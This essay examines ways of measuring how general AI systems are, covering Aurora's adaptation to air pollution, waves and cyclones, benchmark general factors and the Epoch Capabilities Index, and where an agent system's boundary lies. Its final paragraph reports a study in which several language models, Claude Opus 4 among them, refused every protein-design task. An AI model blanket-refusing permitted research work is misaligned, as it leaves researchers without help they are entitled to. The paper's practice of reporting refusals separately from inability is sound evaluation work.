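Bodnar and colleagues describe the compute needed for fine-tuning as modest, which fits three of the rows. Fine-tuning for air pollution took more compute, and its share is also higher because it started from a separate version of Aurora that predicts 12 hours ahead and had a shorter pretraining run.

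Air pollution was probably the largest departure from the pretraining data. CAMS simulates chemical reactions as well as weather, which Bodnar and colleagues estimate takes about ten times as much computing as simulating weather alone. The fine-tuned Aurora matched or beat CAMS on 74% of targets over about six months of 2022. CAMS did better on 12-hour forecasts in the lower atmosphere and on ozone near the top. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Aurora, because both were scored against CAMS's own analysis, which tends to resemble CAMS forecasts.

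The engineers made many changes to Aurora so it could predict air pollution. They gave the pollutants their own decoder (the part of the network that turns internal features back into a map). They let the model predict changes relative to values 12 or 24 hours earlier, because some pollutants follow a daily cycle, and they added maps of average emissions for 2019. Some of Aurora's success at this task is therefore due to human knowledge of air pollution.

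The usable data on ocean waves went back only to 2016. Aurora matched or beat the European Centre's wave model on 86% of wave targets. Waves don't exist on land or under sea ice, so the engineers added an input for each variable to mark where data was present. They also converted wave directions into sines and cosines, since 359 degrees and 1 degree are nearly the same direction.

High-resolution weather was much closer to Aurora's pretraining. A 0.1-degree grid has 6.25 times as many points as the 0.25-degree grid used for most of pretraining. The engineers enlarged the patches into which Aurora divides a map, so the main part of the network handled the same number of patches. As a result, the pretrained model made reasonable predictions at 0.1 degrees before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it had a smaller error than HRES on 92% of targets, though HRES was more accurate on many of the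 shortest forecasts.

Aurora forecast cyclones without any cyclone training. Bodnar and colleagues took the version fine-tuned for 0.25-degree weather and added a simple program that follows the point of lowest pressure from one forecast to the next. Across 158 storms in 2022 and 2023, Aurora's tracks were on average 18% to 24% more accurate than the official forecasts, depending on the region. They delayed Aurora's forecasts by six hours so that it had no more recent information than the agencies did.

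Cyclone tracking is weaker evidence of breadth than it seems. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* explains that large-scale winds mostly determine a cyclone's track, while its intensity also depends heavily on small-scale processes in and around its core. A good global weather model should already predict those winds. The comparison covered tracks but not intensity, so it is better evidence of skill at weather than of a separate ability.

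Each fine-tuning experiment took a small team four to eight weeks, including preparing the data and processing the results. Traditional forecasting models typically take years to develop. Bodnar and colleagues acknowledge that their schedule was possible only because decades of work on those models had produced the data.

### Why Aurora's results don't give a ratio

Bodnar and colleagues found that pretraining Aurora improved performance by an average of 54% for air pollution and 25% for 0.1-degree weather, compared with training the same architecture from scratch. They did not report this comparison for waves or 0.25-degree weather.

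Both figures compare accuracy on a fixed amount of data, whereas adaptation cost compares the amounts of data needed for the same accuracy. Converting one into the other requires a learning curve, which shows how quickly error falls as the number of examples grows. If error falls in proportion to *n*<sup>−α</sup>, where *n* is the number of examples, and pretraining cuts the error by 54%, then:

$$c = 0.46^{1/\alpha}$$

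The ratio is 0.21 when α is 0.5, but only 0.0004 when α is 0.1 and extra data helps very slowly. The same 54% could therefore mean that pretraining saved about four-fifths of the data or nearly all of it. To find out which, the evaluator would have to train the model from scratch several times on different amounts of data, and for some tasks there may not be enough data to reach the pretrained model's score.

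Pretraining helped more with pollution than with high-resolution weather, even though high-resolution weather is closer to the pretraining data, probably because there is less pollution data to train on. The main CAMS analysis set has only 3,410 snapshots, against 10,230 for high-resolution weather, and a network with 1.3 billion parameters learns badly from so few. The size of the benefit therefore depends on how much data the new task has, as well as on how similar it is to the pretraining data.

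The 54% may also partly reflect a difference in training data. Aurora was fine-tuned first on 55,520 snapshots of an older, coarser CAMS record and then on the analysis data. Bodnar and colleagues say in one place that the model trained from scratch used the analysis data, and in another that it used the same data as Aurora. If the from-scratch model never trained on the older record, some of its disadvantage came from having less pollution data.

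### A test farther from the weather

All the tasks in these tests concern the Earth's atmosphere or oceans, as do the further uses that Bodnar and colleagues suggest, including forecasts of sea ice, floods, wildfires and farm output. Such tasks could show that Aurora is broad in Earth science, but not whether its pretraining would help with anything else.

Aurora is awkward to test on distant tasks because it treats every variable as a map on a latitude-longitude grid, joins the left and right edges because the Earth is round, and labels each patch with its area on the planet's surface. An evaluator could still put other data on a grid, and a sensible series of tests might start with another planet's atmosphere, followed by fluid flowing through a pipe, satellite images of land cover, and photographs of household objects. The ratio would probably rise towards 1 as the tasks became more distant,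 and the point where it did would be more informative than another success with the weather.

### Transfer between protein tasks

Protein research offers a second setting for this kind of test, because unlabelled sequences are plentiful and laboratory measurements are expensive. *Insights Into the Inner Workings of Transformer Models for Protein Function Prediction* (2023) describes how researchers borrowed the method from language models. They train a network to fill in hidden amino acids in a sequence, or to predict the next one, and then reuse it to predict what a protein does. Networks trained this way are called protein language models. AlphaFold also takes sequences as input, but it is not a protein language model.

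*Deep transfer learning in the assessment of the quality of protein models* (2018) explains that most of a deep network works as a feature extractor, so researchers can train it on a large problem and reuse its features on a smaller, related one.

A fair test of how much pretraining helps needs a copy of the network with random parameters. Even an untrained network's output depends on the amino acid sequence it receives, so a classifier can sometimes get useful information from it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a classifier predicts protein function correctly 80% of the time from pretrained features, 70% from the same network with random parameters, and 65% from a simple count of each amino acid. Pretraining then accounts for 10 points of the 15-point gain over the simple count, and the architecture for the other 5.

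The comparison should include the simple method because it can be surprisingly accurate. According to *Deep transfer learning in the assessment of the quality of protein models*, by 2018 statistics from aligned sequences of related proteins could predict some local features of protein structure with close to 80% accuracy. A pretrained model that scored 82% on such a task would have learned something useful, but much less than its score alone suggests.

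Model size seems to be a poor substitute for measuring transfer directly. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a paper on how protein models begin a sequence, cites a November 2024 study titled *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*, though performing well does not necessarily mean matching the largest models. Aurora's scaling test does not settle whether larger models transfer better. Its error fell by about 6% for every tenfold increase in parameters, but Bodnar and colleagues measured this on weather data before any fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence about new tasks.

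Even excellent transfer between protein tasks would show only breadth within biology. A model that predicted structure, function and stability from the same features would, much like Aurora, handle several related tasks in one domain.

### What can distort the ratio

Comparing a pretrained model with a randomly initialized copy separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the architecture, but it can make large models look too good, because a huge network trained from scratch on a small dataset is often a poor way to solve the problem. Suppose a pretrained model needs 1,000 examples, a randomly initialized copy needs 100,000, and a small network designed for the task needs 5,000. The ratio of examples needed is 0.01 against the copy and 0.2 against the small network. The first ratio isolates the value of pretraining, while the second is closer to what someone with a real problem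 wants to know.

Baselines also need as much care as the model under test. Bodnar and colleagues report putting considerable effort into training the 0.1-degree model from scratch, which makes the 25% figure more believable. An evaluator who tunes the pretrained model much more than the baseline can get an impressive ratio regardless of what the model learned in pretraining.

The choice of target tasks can matter more than the model does. A model with a ratio of 0.01 on near tasks and 0.95 on distant ones averages 0.10 if nine out of ten tasks are near, and 0.86 if nine out of ten are distant. The evaluator therefore needs a way to decide which tasks are near, and using the ratio itself would be circular. Shared input variables and shared physical laws are possible guides, but they can disagree. For instance, wind creates most ocean waves, but waves and weather share few variables.

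A low ratio can mean either that the model is broad or that the two tasks are nearly the same. Under the transfer rule for counting tasks, Aurora's easy adaptation from weather to waves is a reason to count them as one task, which would make the model look narrower. An evaluator can't use adaptation results to distinguish between these explanations without setting the task boundaries beforehand.

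Costs also change as methods improve. LoRA dates from 2021, so a model released in 2020 had a lower adaptation cost a year later, although its parameters were the same. Progress can also raise the ratio. If a better training method reduced the number of examples needed to train from scratch from 100,000 to 20,000, while the pretrained model still needed 1,000, the ratio would rise from 0.01 to 0.05 and the model would look less general. A measured ratio therefore needs a date and a description of the method, and it gives only an upper limit on the minimum adaptation cost.

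Finally, the ratio does not include the resources used in pretraining. That is reasonable when many tasks share one pretrained model, but a model with only two uses may never save enough on those tasks to make up for its pretraining.

### Ranking systems by speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure speed of adaptation instead of generality. Their target is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain.

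There is a decent argument for defining generality by speed of learning instead of performance. A definition based on performance needs tests of everything a system should be able to do, and that list keeps growing. Speed of learning seems to avoid this problem because an evaluator can measure it without checking every skill.

Goldfeder and colleagues do not yet offer a formula, experiment or ranking for their proposal, and speed could mean several things. If one system learns a task from 1,000 examples in ten days and another needs 50,000 examples but only two hours, which one is faster depends on whether speed is measured in examples or time.

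Combining learning times across tasks is also difficult, because the ranking of systems can depend on how the times are averaged. Suppose one system takes an hour to learn the first task and 100 hours to learn the second, while a rival takes ten hours for each. The rival has the shorter average time, 10 hours against 50.5, but the first system has the higher average speed, about 0.5 tasks per hour against 0.1. An evaluator would have to choose between these averages, and would also need a list of tasks, a weight for each and a required score. Measuring adaptation would therefore still require the growing list of tasks that Goldfeder and colleagues hoped to avoid, now as tasks to learn.

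Goldfeder and colleagues reject human performance as the benchmark for progress, yet their definition requires a system to exceed humans at human tasks. They set no required score for tasks outside the human domain, such as forecasting a global grid.

At four to eight weeks per task, a team could adapt Aurora to between 6 and 13 tasks a year. That figure reflects the speed of Aurora and its engineers together, and most of the time may have gone on preparing data. The same model would look more adaptable with a larger team. A ranking by speed would also have to exclude skills a system already has, such as addition for a pocket calculator. Otherwise it would reward stored knowledge, which Chollet was trying to subtract.

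Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold as a successful specialist, but a frozen AlphaFold would rank near the bottom for adaptability. They might answer that the adaptable system is a larger one that builds and combines specialists. The evaluator would then be rating that larger system, including any people in it, rather than AlphaFold.

### Verdict on the four systems

The evidence supports a classification but not a score. The table gives the likely result of a full test, and most entries are informed guesses.

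| System | Probably cheap to learn | Probably little help from pretraining | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Other predictions about proteins | Weather, language, photographs | Narrow |
| GraphCast | Weather data from other sources, perhaps other fluids | Proteins, language | Narrow |
| Aurora | Forecasts of the atmosphere and oceans | Proteins, language | Broad within one domain |
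| Fable 5.2 | Most tasks with text or images as input | Global weather grids | General, with gaps |

AlphaFold's features presumably contain a lot of information about proteins, so it could be adapted to other tasks, which would make it broader within biology. Better structure predictions alone wouldn't reduce the data or compute it needs to learn to forecast the weather, so they wouldn't make it look more general.

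GraphCast's developers had already adapted it by fine-tuning the ERA5-pretrained model on the European Centre's operational data, which changed the source of the data but left the task almost the same. Bodnar and colleagues compared Aurora with this version on the same kind of data and found that Aurora matched or beat it on 94% of targets. This shows greater skill at weather forecasting but not greater breadth.

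The evidence of breadth is stronger for Aurora because it learned to forecast pollutants and waves that were absent from its pretraining data. Its success still depended on a shared physical system, gridded data and engineers who adjusted the network for each task. On this evidence, Aurora is best described as broad within one domain. Calling it general would require a low ratio on a task unrelated to the Earth.

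Claude Fable 5.2 would do best on this measure, but the ratio would be nearly useless for comparing it with other language models. Its architecture, trained from random parameters on 200 labelled customer letters, would probably never learn to read them, whereas the pretrained model might sort them from a one-sentence instruction. Both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore have ratios close to zero on that task and thousands like it. The raw number of examples each model needs would distinguish them better. Outsiders also couldn't calculate Claude Fable 5.2's ratio, because only Anthropic has its architecture.

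## General factors across benchmarks

Measuring the resources a model needs to adapt requires new training runs for every task. Benchmark scores are much easier to obtain, because developers and independent evaluators already publish them for hundreds of language models. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on the others, a single number might summarise most of what the tests measure.

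### From a table of scores to one number

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds. He proposed that a single variable, general intelligence or *g*, explains this pattern. *g* was the first general factor, a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the variation in many subjects' scores on many tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor's share of the variation at 40% to 50%.

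The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each subject and a column for each test. The evaluator standardises each column, subtracting the test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, then works out the correlation between every pair of columns. Principal component analysis finds the weights, one per test, that make the weighted sum of the standardised scores vary as much as possible from subject to subject. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.) This sum is the first component, and each subject has a score on it:

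$$G(m) = \sum_j v_j \, z_{mj}$$

Here *z<sub>mj</sub>* is the standardised score of subject *m* on test *j*, and *v<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of that test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses this formula with language models as the subjects.

The first component's share of the total variation shows how well one number summarises the table. If *K* tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with each other, the share is:

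$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of their variance. With *K* tests, this share can never fall below 1/*K*, so even five unrelated tests would give at least 20%. A high share is therefore weaker evidence of a general factor when there are few tests.

Factor analysis is a related method that models only the variation the tests share and treats the rest as specific to each test. Its percentages are usually a little lower, so figures from the two methods aren't strictly comparable.

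### A property of a population

A correlation between tests describes how people differ, so one person's scores can't show one. If everyone scored the same on each test, there would be no general factor, even if each person could do every task.

A population of narrow systems can also have a near-perfect general factor. Suppose three calculators, which handle 4, 8 and 12 digits, take tests of addition, subtraction and multiplication. The 12-digit calculator would do best on all three tests and the 4-digit one worst, so the correlations between test scores would be close to 1, even though none of the calculators is general.

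Ilić and Gignac accept part of this consequence. They follow an earlier proposal by Gignac and a co-author that artificial general intelligence should refer to the pattern of positive correlations rather than a human level of ability. This pattern can exist among weak systems as well as strong ones.

Krakauer separates two claims that *g* can cover. One is the statistical fact that test scores rise and fall together. The other is that a single mental capacity causes this, which doesn't follow from the correlation. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, pointed out that scores would also correlate if each test drew on many small skills and the tests shared some of them.

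### One factor or three

Several studies have run this kind of analysis on language models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used data from HELM, a large set of benchmark results, and kept only models with fewer than three missing scores. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and cut them to 591 by removing near-duplicates with a clustering algorithm and a rule that compared names. Two larger versions of the sample gave very similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, and Krakauer collected his from technical reports and outside evaluations.

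| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 33%, 31% and 17% for three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | About 66% for one factor, according to Krakauer |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% for one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% for the first component |

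The 2023 result seems to contradict the others, but one dominant component and three related factors can both describe the same scores. Burnell and colleagues interpreted their three factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word), and concluded that language models don't have one monolithic ability. However, the average correlation between their 27 tests was 0.56, so by the formula above the first principal component must account for at least 58% of the variation. Their method divides the shared variation among several factors instead of giving as much as possible to one, and the three factors correlate with each other at 0.22 to 0.51. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that their model fitted somewhat poorly, as they expected with only 29 subjects.

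*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out results better than a general factor alone, scoring 0.95 against 0.90, where random guessing scores 0.5. Separate benchmark factors with no general factor also scored 0.95, but were worse at reproducing the correlations between tests.

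The choice of tests also matters. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, the disagreement over one factor or three shows that researchers haven't met the method's preconditions. One precondition is a set of tests diverse enough to cover nearly all the relevant abilities, which took psychologists decades to develop for people. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models an image version of Raven's matrices, a puzzle in which the subject completes a pattern of shapes. The scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. At most ten models took the puzzles, so the figure is very uncertain, but it suggests that a high general factor partly reflects how similar the standard benchmarks are.

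### Krakauer's claim that the factor is weakening

Krakauer also examined how the general factor changes over time. He grouped models by release period and used four tests covering general knowledge, two kinds of mathematics and coding. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among the four released from September 2024. He suggests that models began to specialise when developers introduced ones that reason at length before answering.

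The 64% is very weak evidence because random numbers for four models on four tests would give a first component of roughly 60% on average. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time, the first component's share stayed above 90%. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

He also argues for specialisation from the residuals, the parts of the scores left after he removed the first component from the five-test table. Of the 10 correlations between the tests' residuals, 7 were negative, and the average was −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off between reasoning and routine execution that the general factor had hidden. But most of this result follows from arithmetic. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's residuals add up to about zero, and a model that is above expectation on one test has to be below it on others.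 With five tests, this forces the average correlation to be about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science at 0.59, are better evidence of specialisation.

Krakauer's text also gives inconsistent counts of test pairs. He reports 28 positive correlations across six benchmarks, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs. Eight benchmarks form 28, and he gives that number elsewhere. All the correlations he counts are positive, so the error doesn't affect his finding that scores rise and fall together.

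### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have been run on every benchmark, so tables of scores have many gaps. The research organisation Epoch AI handles these gaps with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this as stitching benchmarks together. Scores from models run on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, so evaluators can compare models that were never run on the same benchmark.

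Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at the core of an earlier version:

$$\text{predicted score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Each model *m* has a single capability value, *C<sub>m</sub>*. Each benchmark *b* has a difficulty, *D<sub>b</sub>*, and a slope, *α<sub>b</sub>*, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, a model one point higher should score 73%, and a model two points higher should score 88%. Epoch chooses the values that best match the published scores, then rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

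The index assumes that one dimension is enough to summarize benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tests this with a principal component analysis of the underlying data. The first component explains about half of the variation. The second is much smaller and only borderline significant. It gives positive weight to tests in which models operate software, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

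### What might produce the factor

Release dates could explain the general factor, because later models tend to be better at everything. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. To control for this, Krakauer fitted a trend line to each test and analysed only how far models were above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates explain some of the factor but probably not most of it.

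Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in data from the Open LLM Leaderboard appears to be a proxy for model size. In an alternative statistical model, size affects several separate capabilities, and the dominant factor disappears. Hardy and colleagues likewise link about 40% of the variation in scores to size. They also point out that many entries are modified copies of a few base models, so the thousands of entries provide much less independent evidence than they seem to. Size and general ability may still be compatible explanations, because if larger models do improve at everything, that is a reason to think they are gaining something general.

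Shared training data is harder to rule out. Krakauer notes that language models train on overlapping internet text and that developers optimise for known benchmarks. Statistical corrections cannot remove an influence that nearly every model in the table shares.

Epoch AI's post on Claudiness describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. The post treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

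Language models would be broad in either world, but in the deep world a model with a high score should also do well on an unfamiliar task. In the contingent world, it might do well only if its developers had prepared it for that kind of task.

### Adding specialists to the table

So far, every subject has been a language model. The results are very different when specialists are included. In this invented example, each of three language models scores equally well on all three tests, while each specialist has mastered only one.

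| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak language model | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Middling language model | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Strong language model | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Specialist 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Specialist 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With only the three language models, every correlation between tests is 1 and the first component explains all of the variation. With all six systems, the correlations fall to about −0.13 and the first component explains about 38%, barely above the minimum of 33% for three tests.

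The first component also stops measuring general ability and becomes a contrast between tests, such as a high score on test 1 and a low score on test 2. Several such contrasts explain the same amount of variance, so any of them could be the first component. All three language models score zero on every one of these contrasts, although the strong model has four times the weak one's marks. Adding the three specialists turns the first component by 90 degrees. In Krakauer's five-test data, DeepSeek V3 changed the first component more than any other added model, and it turned it by 6.4 degrees.

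None of the language models changed, so the general factor depends on which other systems are in the table. This is a minor problem for human psychology, because the human population is fairly stable. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) points out that the population of AI systems changes constantly, and recommends estimating each system's capabilities independently of the others. The measure of evenness up to a level of difficulty is independent in this way when the difficulties come from the problems themselves. Even within the ECI, a model's value can shift slightly when Epoch adds other models.

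### Missing scores and zeros

Real specialist systems usually don't distort the table because they have no scores in it. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for the ECI, and its component analysis used only models with at least eight. AlphaFold, GraphCast and Aurora have no results on these benchmarks.

Estimating a system's missing benchmark scores can be worse than leaving the system out. Epoch's component analysis estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. If a model that could only write code had eight coding scores, the procedure would estimate its law and biology scores from models that code about as well. Most of those models are general, so the specialist would look general too.

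The evaluator could enter zeros instead. Suppose three language models score 20, 50 and 80 on both a law test and a coding test, and all score 0 on a protein test. The protein test's correlations are undefined because its scores don't vary. Suppose the evaluator then adds AlphaFold, which scores 100 on proteins and 0 on the other two tests. The first component now explains 88% of the variation, which looks like a strong general factor, but the protein test has a negative weight (−0.53, against 0.60 for each of the others). AlphaFold therefore scores lowest on this component, and its high protein score lowers its result.

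AlphaFold wouldn't look more general if it improved. Raising its protein score from 50 to 100 changes nothing in this table, because after standardisation the column shows only that AlphaFold scored above zero and the other systems didn't.

The ECI formula has a different problem with zeros. Suppose a specialist scores 100% on one benchmark and 0% on three others, and all four have the same difficulty and slope. The formula gives each model a single capability value, and the value that best fits the specialist's scores predicts 25% on every benchmark. A weak but broad model that scored 25% on all four would get the same index, just as the two would have the same simple average. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores even if they are very capable within their domain.

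### Departure from the expected profile

The specialist and the weak broad model have the same index, but the formula predicts the broad model's scores exactly and the specialist's badly. An evaluator could try using the size of the prediction errors to measure narrowness.

Epoch already publishes something similar for language models. It recalculates a model's capability from the benchmarks in one field, keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is better at mathematics than expected from its overall results. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have been above their general index in software engineering across most generations. They have been below it in mathematics, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point.

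To turn such differences into one number, the evaluator could take the typical size of a model's prediction errors over *B* benchmarks:

$$d(m) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \big(\text{observed}_{mb} - \text{predicted}_{mb}\big)^2}$$

Departure distinguishes the weak broad model from the specialist, which the index did not. The weak broad model has a departure of 0. The specialist is 75 points above the prediction on one benchmark and 25 points below it on the other three, and has a departure of 0.43.

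Departure measures how uneven a system's scores are, not how narrow the system is, so it doesn't fall steadily as a system becomes broader. A system that masters two of the four benchmarks has a departure of 0.50, which makes it look narrower than the specialist that masters one. A specialist that masters one benchmark out of a hundred has a departure of only 0.10, because the formula correctly predicts that it will do badly on nearly everything. Dividing by the largest departure possible for a given average score would correct that low figure, but then every all-or-nothing system would score 1, whether it had mastered one benchmark or fifty.

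It also treats strengths and weaknesses alike. If a model that scored 80% on everything improved to 100% on one test, its departure would rise even though it had lost no ability.

The expected profile comes from language models, so a person measured against it could also look narrow. In the tests by Haznitrama and colleagues, people scored about 0.43 on average on the text version of Raven's matrices and about 0.81 on the image version, while the language models did better on text. People would depart from the profile because their abilities are unlike a language model's, so the departure wouldn't measure how many things they can do.

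### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter define intelligence, but they reject any single scale for it because reducing it to one quantity requires arbitrary choices. If one formula rates a system at 3.56, another about as plausible will give a very different score. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar to people, and they conclude that neither a silly mistake nor an excellent IQ score shows much about a system's overall abilities.

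A defender of general factors could reply that the method avoids arbitrary weights by taking them from the data. This is reasonable for language models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated, but across standard benchmarks the correlations are fairly strong. One number therefore summarises a table of benchmark scores reasonably well, although it can miss unusual abilities like the image puzzles.

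Once specialists such as AlphaFold are in the comparison, the correlations between benchmarks depend on how many specialists the evaluator includes. That choice is as arbitrary as choosing the benchmark weights directly, so deriving the weights from the correlations does not make them less arbitrary.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject a sharp division between narrow and general systems, because every system is narrow in some ways. But they accept that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric.

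### Verdict on the four systems

General factors can't classify the three specialists. The first column of results below uses benchmark tables as they are, and the second assumes a score of zero for every test a system can't take.

| System | Existing tables | With zeros for missing scores |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No score | Last |
| GraphCast | No score | Last |
| Aurora | No score | Last |
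| Claude Fable 5.2 | Probably near the top | Probably near the top |

The order in the second column looks right, but Aurora ties with AlphaFold because the tables contain no tests of waves or air pollution. Fable 5.2's high position would also reflect its strength rather than its breadth. Krakauer's rescaled scores run from 0 for Llama 2 70B Chat to 100 for o1-preview, although both models attempt the same kinds of question.

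Adding scientific tests doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the table has six tests (protein structures, weather, ocean waves, air pollution, writing and coding), and each of the four systems scores 100 on those it can do and 0 on the rest. Aurora's scores include those of its fine-tuned versions. The first component explains about 55% of the variation and ranks the systems in the order Aurora, GraphCast, AlphaFold, Fable 5.2. The direction is arbitrary, so the reverse order is equally valid. The component contrasts forecasting with language and doesn't measure how general a system is.

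## Applying a measure to a working system

A table of benchmark scores has one row per system, and so far most of these systems have been single trained models. Working products often combine several models with ordinary software, instructions and people, so an evaluator has to decide which of these parts to score before running any test.

### Where the system ends

AlphaFold could be part of several products. A biologist might run it alone, a company might put a chat window in front of it, or a language-model agent might call it as one of many tools. Such an agent works in steps, running software and reading the results before deciding what to do next.

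*Zephyrus* (Varambally, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answers questions about weather by writing code. Its tools include an archive of past weather, a place-name lookup, climate statistics, a climate simulator and Stormer, a neural weather model. The paper's benchmark has 2,230 written questions of 49 types, ranging from looking up a temperature to writing a forecast report. Language models that saw only the text got 13% to 18% right, while agents with the tools got 44% to 61%.

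The developers then removed tools one at a time, using the same language model and half of the questions.

| Tools available | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All | 56.7% |
| All except the climate simulator | 55.6% |
| All except Stormer | 44.3% |
| All except the place-name lookup | 37.2% |
| Only the place-name lookup and climate statistics | 18.6% |

Stormer, a global weather model, adds 12.4 percentage points to the agent's score. Without it, the agent's accuracy on two types of forecasting question fell from a third to zero. The place-name lookup adds more, 19.5 points, because most of the questions name a place and fewer need a forecast. A tool's contribution to an agent's score is therefore a poor guide to how skilled or general the tool is.

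In Stanford's Virtual Lab, language-model agents took the roles of a lead scientist, specialists and a critic to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* that the agents assembled a pipeline from a protein language model, a version of AlphaFold and the design software Rosetta. The pipeline produced 92 candidates, two of which gained new binding abilities in laboratory tests. Stanford (2025) says the agents took a few days. Humans wrote about 1% of the text but did all the laboratory work, so an evaluator who scored "the agents" on designing and testing nanobodies would be scoring people as well.

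In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, 2026), a language model operated the protein-design software Rosetta. The model matched specialised models and human experts, but only inside an environment designed for the purpose. With prompting alone, it often failed to write commands that Rosetta could run. The same model and software could therefore pass or fail a protein-design task depending on the environment's code, which is separate from both.

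A hypothetical list of ten tasks, nine written and one on protein structure, shows how the boundary affects coverage. The language model passes eight of the nine written tasks.

| System | Coverage |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold alone | 10% |
| Language model alone | 80% |
| Language model that can call AlphaFold | 90% |
| AlphaFold behind a chat window that answers only protein questions | 10% |

AlphaFold is equally narrow in every row. The third row describes a general system, but being part of that system doesn't make AlphaFold general, or mean that the language model has learned to fold proteins. I think the simplest rule is that the combined score applies only to the whole system, and that each part is scored separately if anyone wants a score for it. The system boundary should also include only the tools that the evaluator supplied. Otherwise, any agent with internet access would get credit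 for every model it could download.

An evaluator can sometimes isolate one part of a system by replacing another with a perfect substitute. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains an agent to write weather reports and gives it the true later state of the atmosphere instead of a forecast, so the agent's scores measure reporting, not prediction. An evaluator can also test a system without its language model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which removing the model left the accuracy of several forecasting systems unchanged or improved it.

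### General models with a narrow job

A chat interface can also make a broad model look narrow. *A Modular LLM-Agent System for Transparent Multi-Parameter Weather Interpretation* (2025) mentions a chatbot from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that gives access to weather and climate data. If a chatbot like this runs on a general language model, the model can probably also translate a letter, even if the interface doesn't let users ask for that.

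El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer a definition that counts the tasks outside users can request. By that definition, such a chatbot is specialised, which is a sensible description of the product. But the operator could widen the chatbot's range of tasks in minutes by changing its instructions, while no change of instructions would make GraphCast translate a letter. The two systems may have equal coverage, but they differ greatly in what they need in order to learn a new task.

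Restrictions that come from training are harder to judge from outside. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan et al., 2026) tested 15 language models on using protein-design tools for sensitive work. Seven refused every task. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the two best performers, while Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released at the same time, refused everything. Those refusals don't show that Opus 4 knew less about proteins. The paper leaves refusals out of its averages and reports them separately, so that unwillingness isn't counted as inability.

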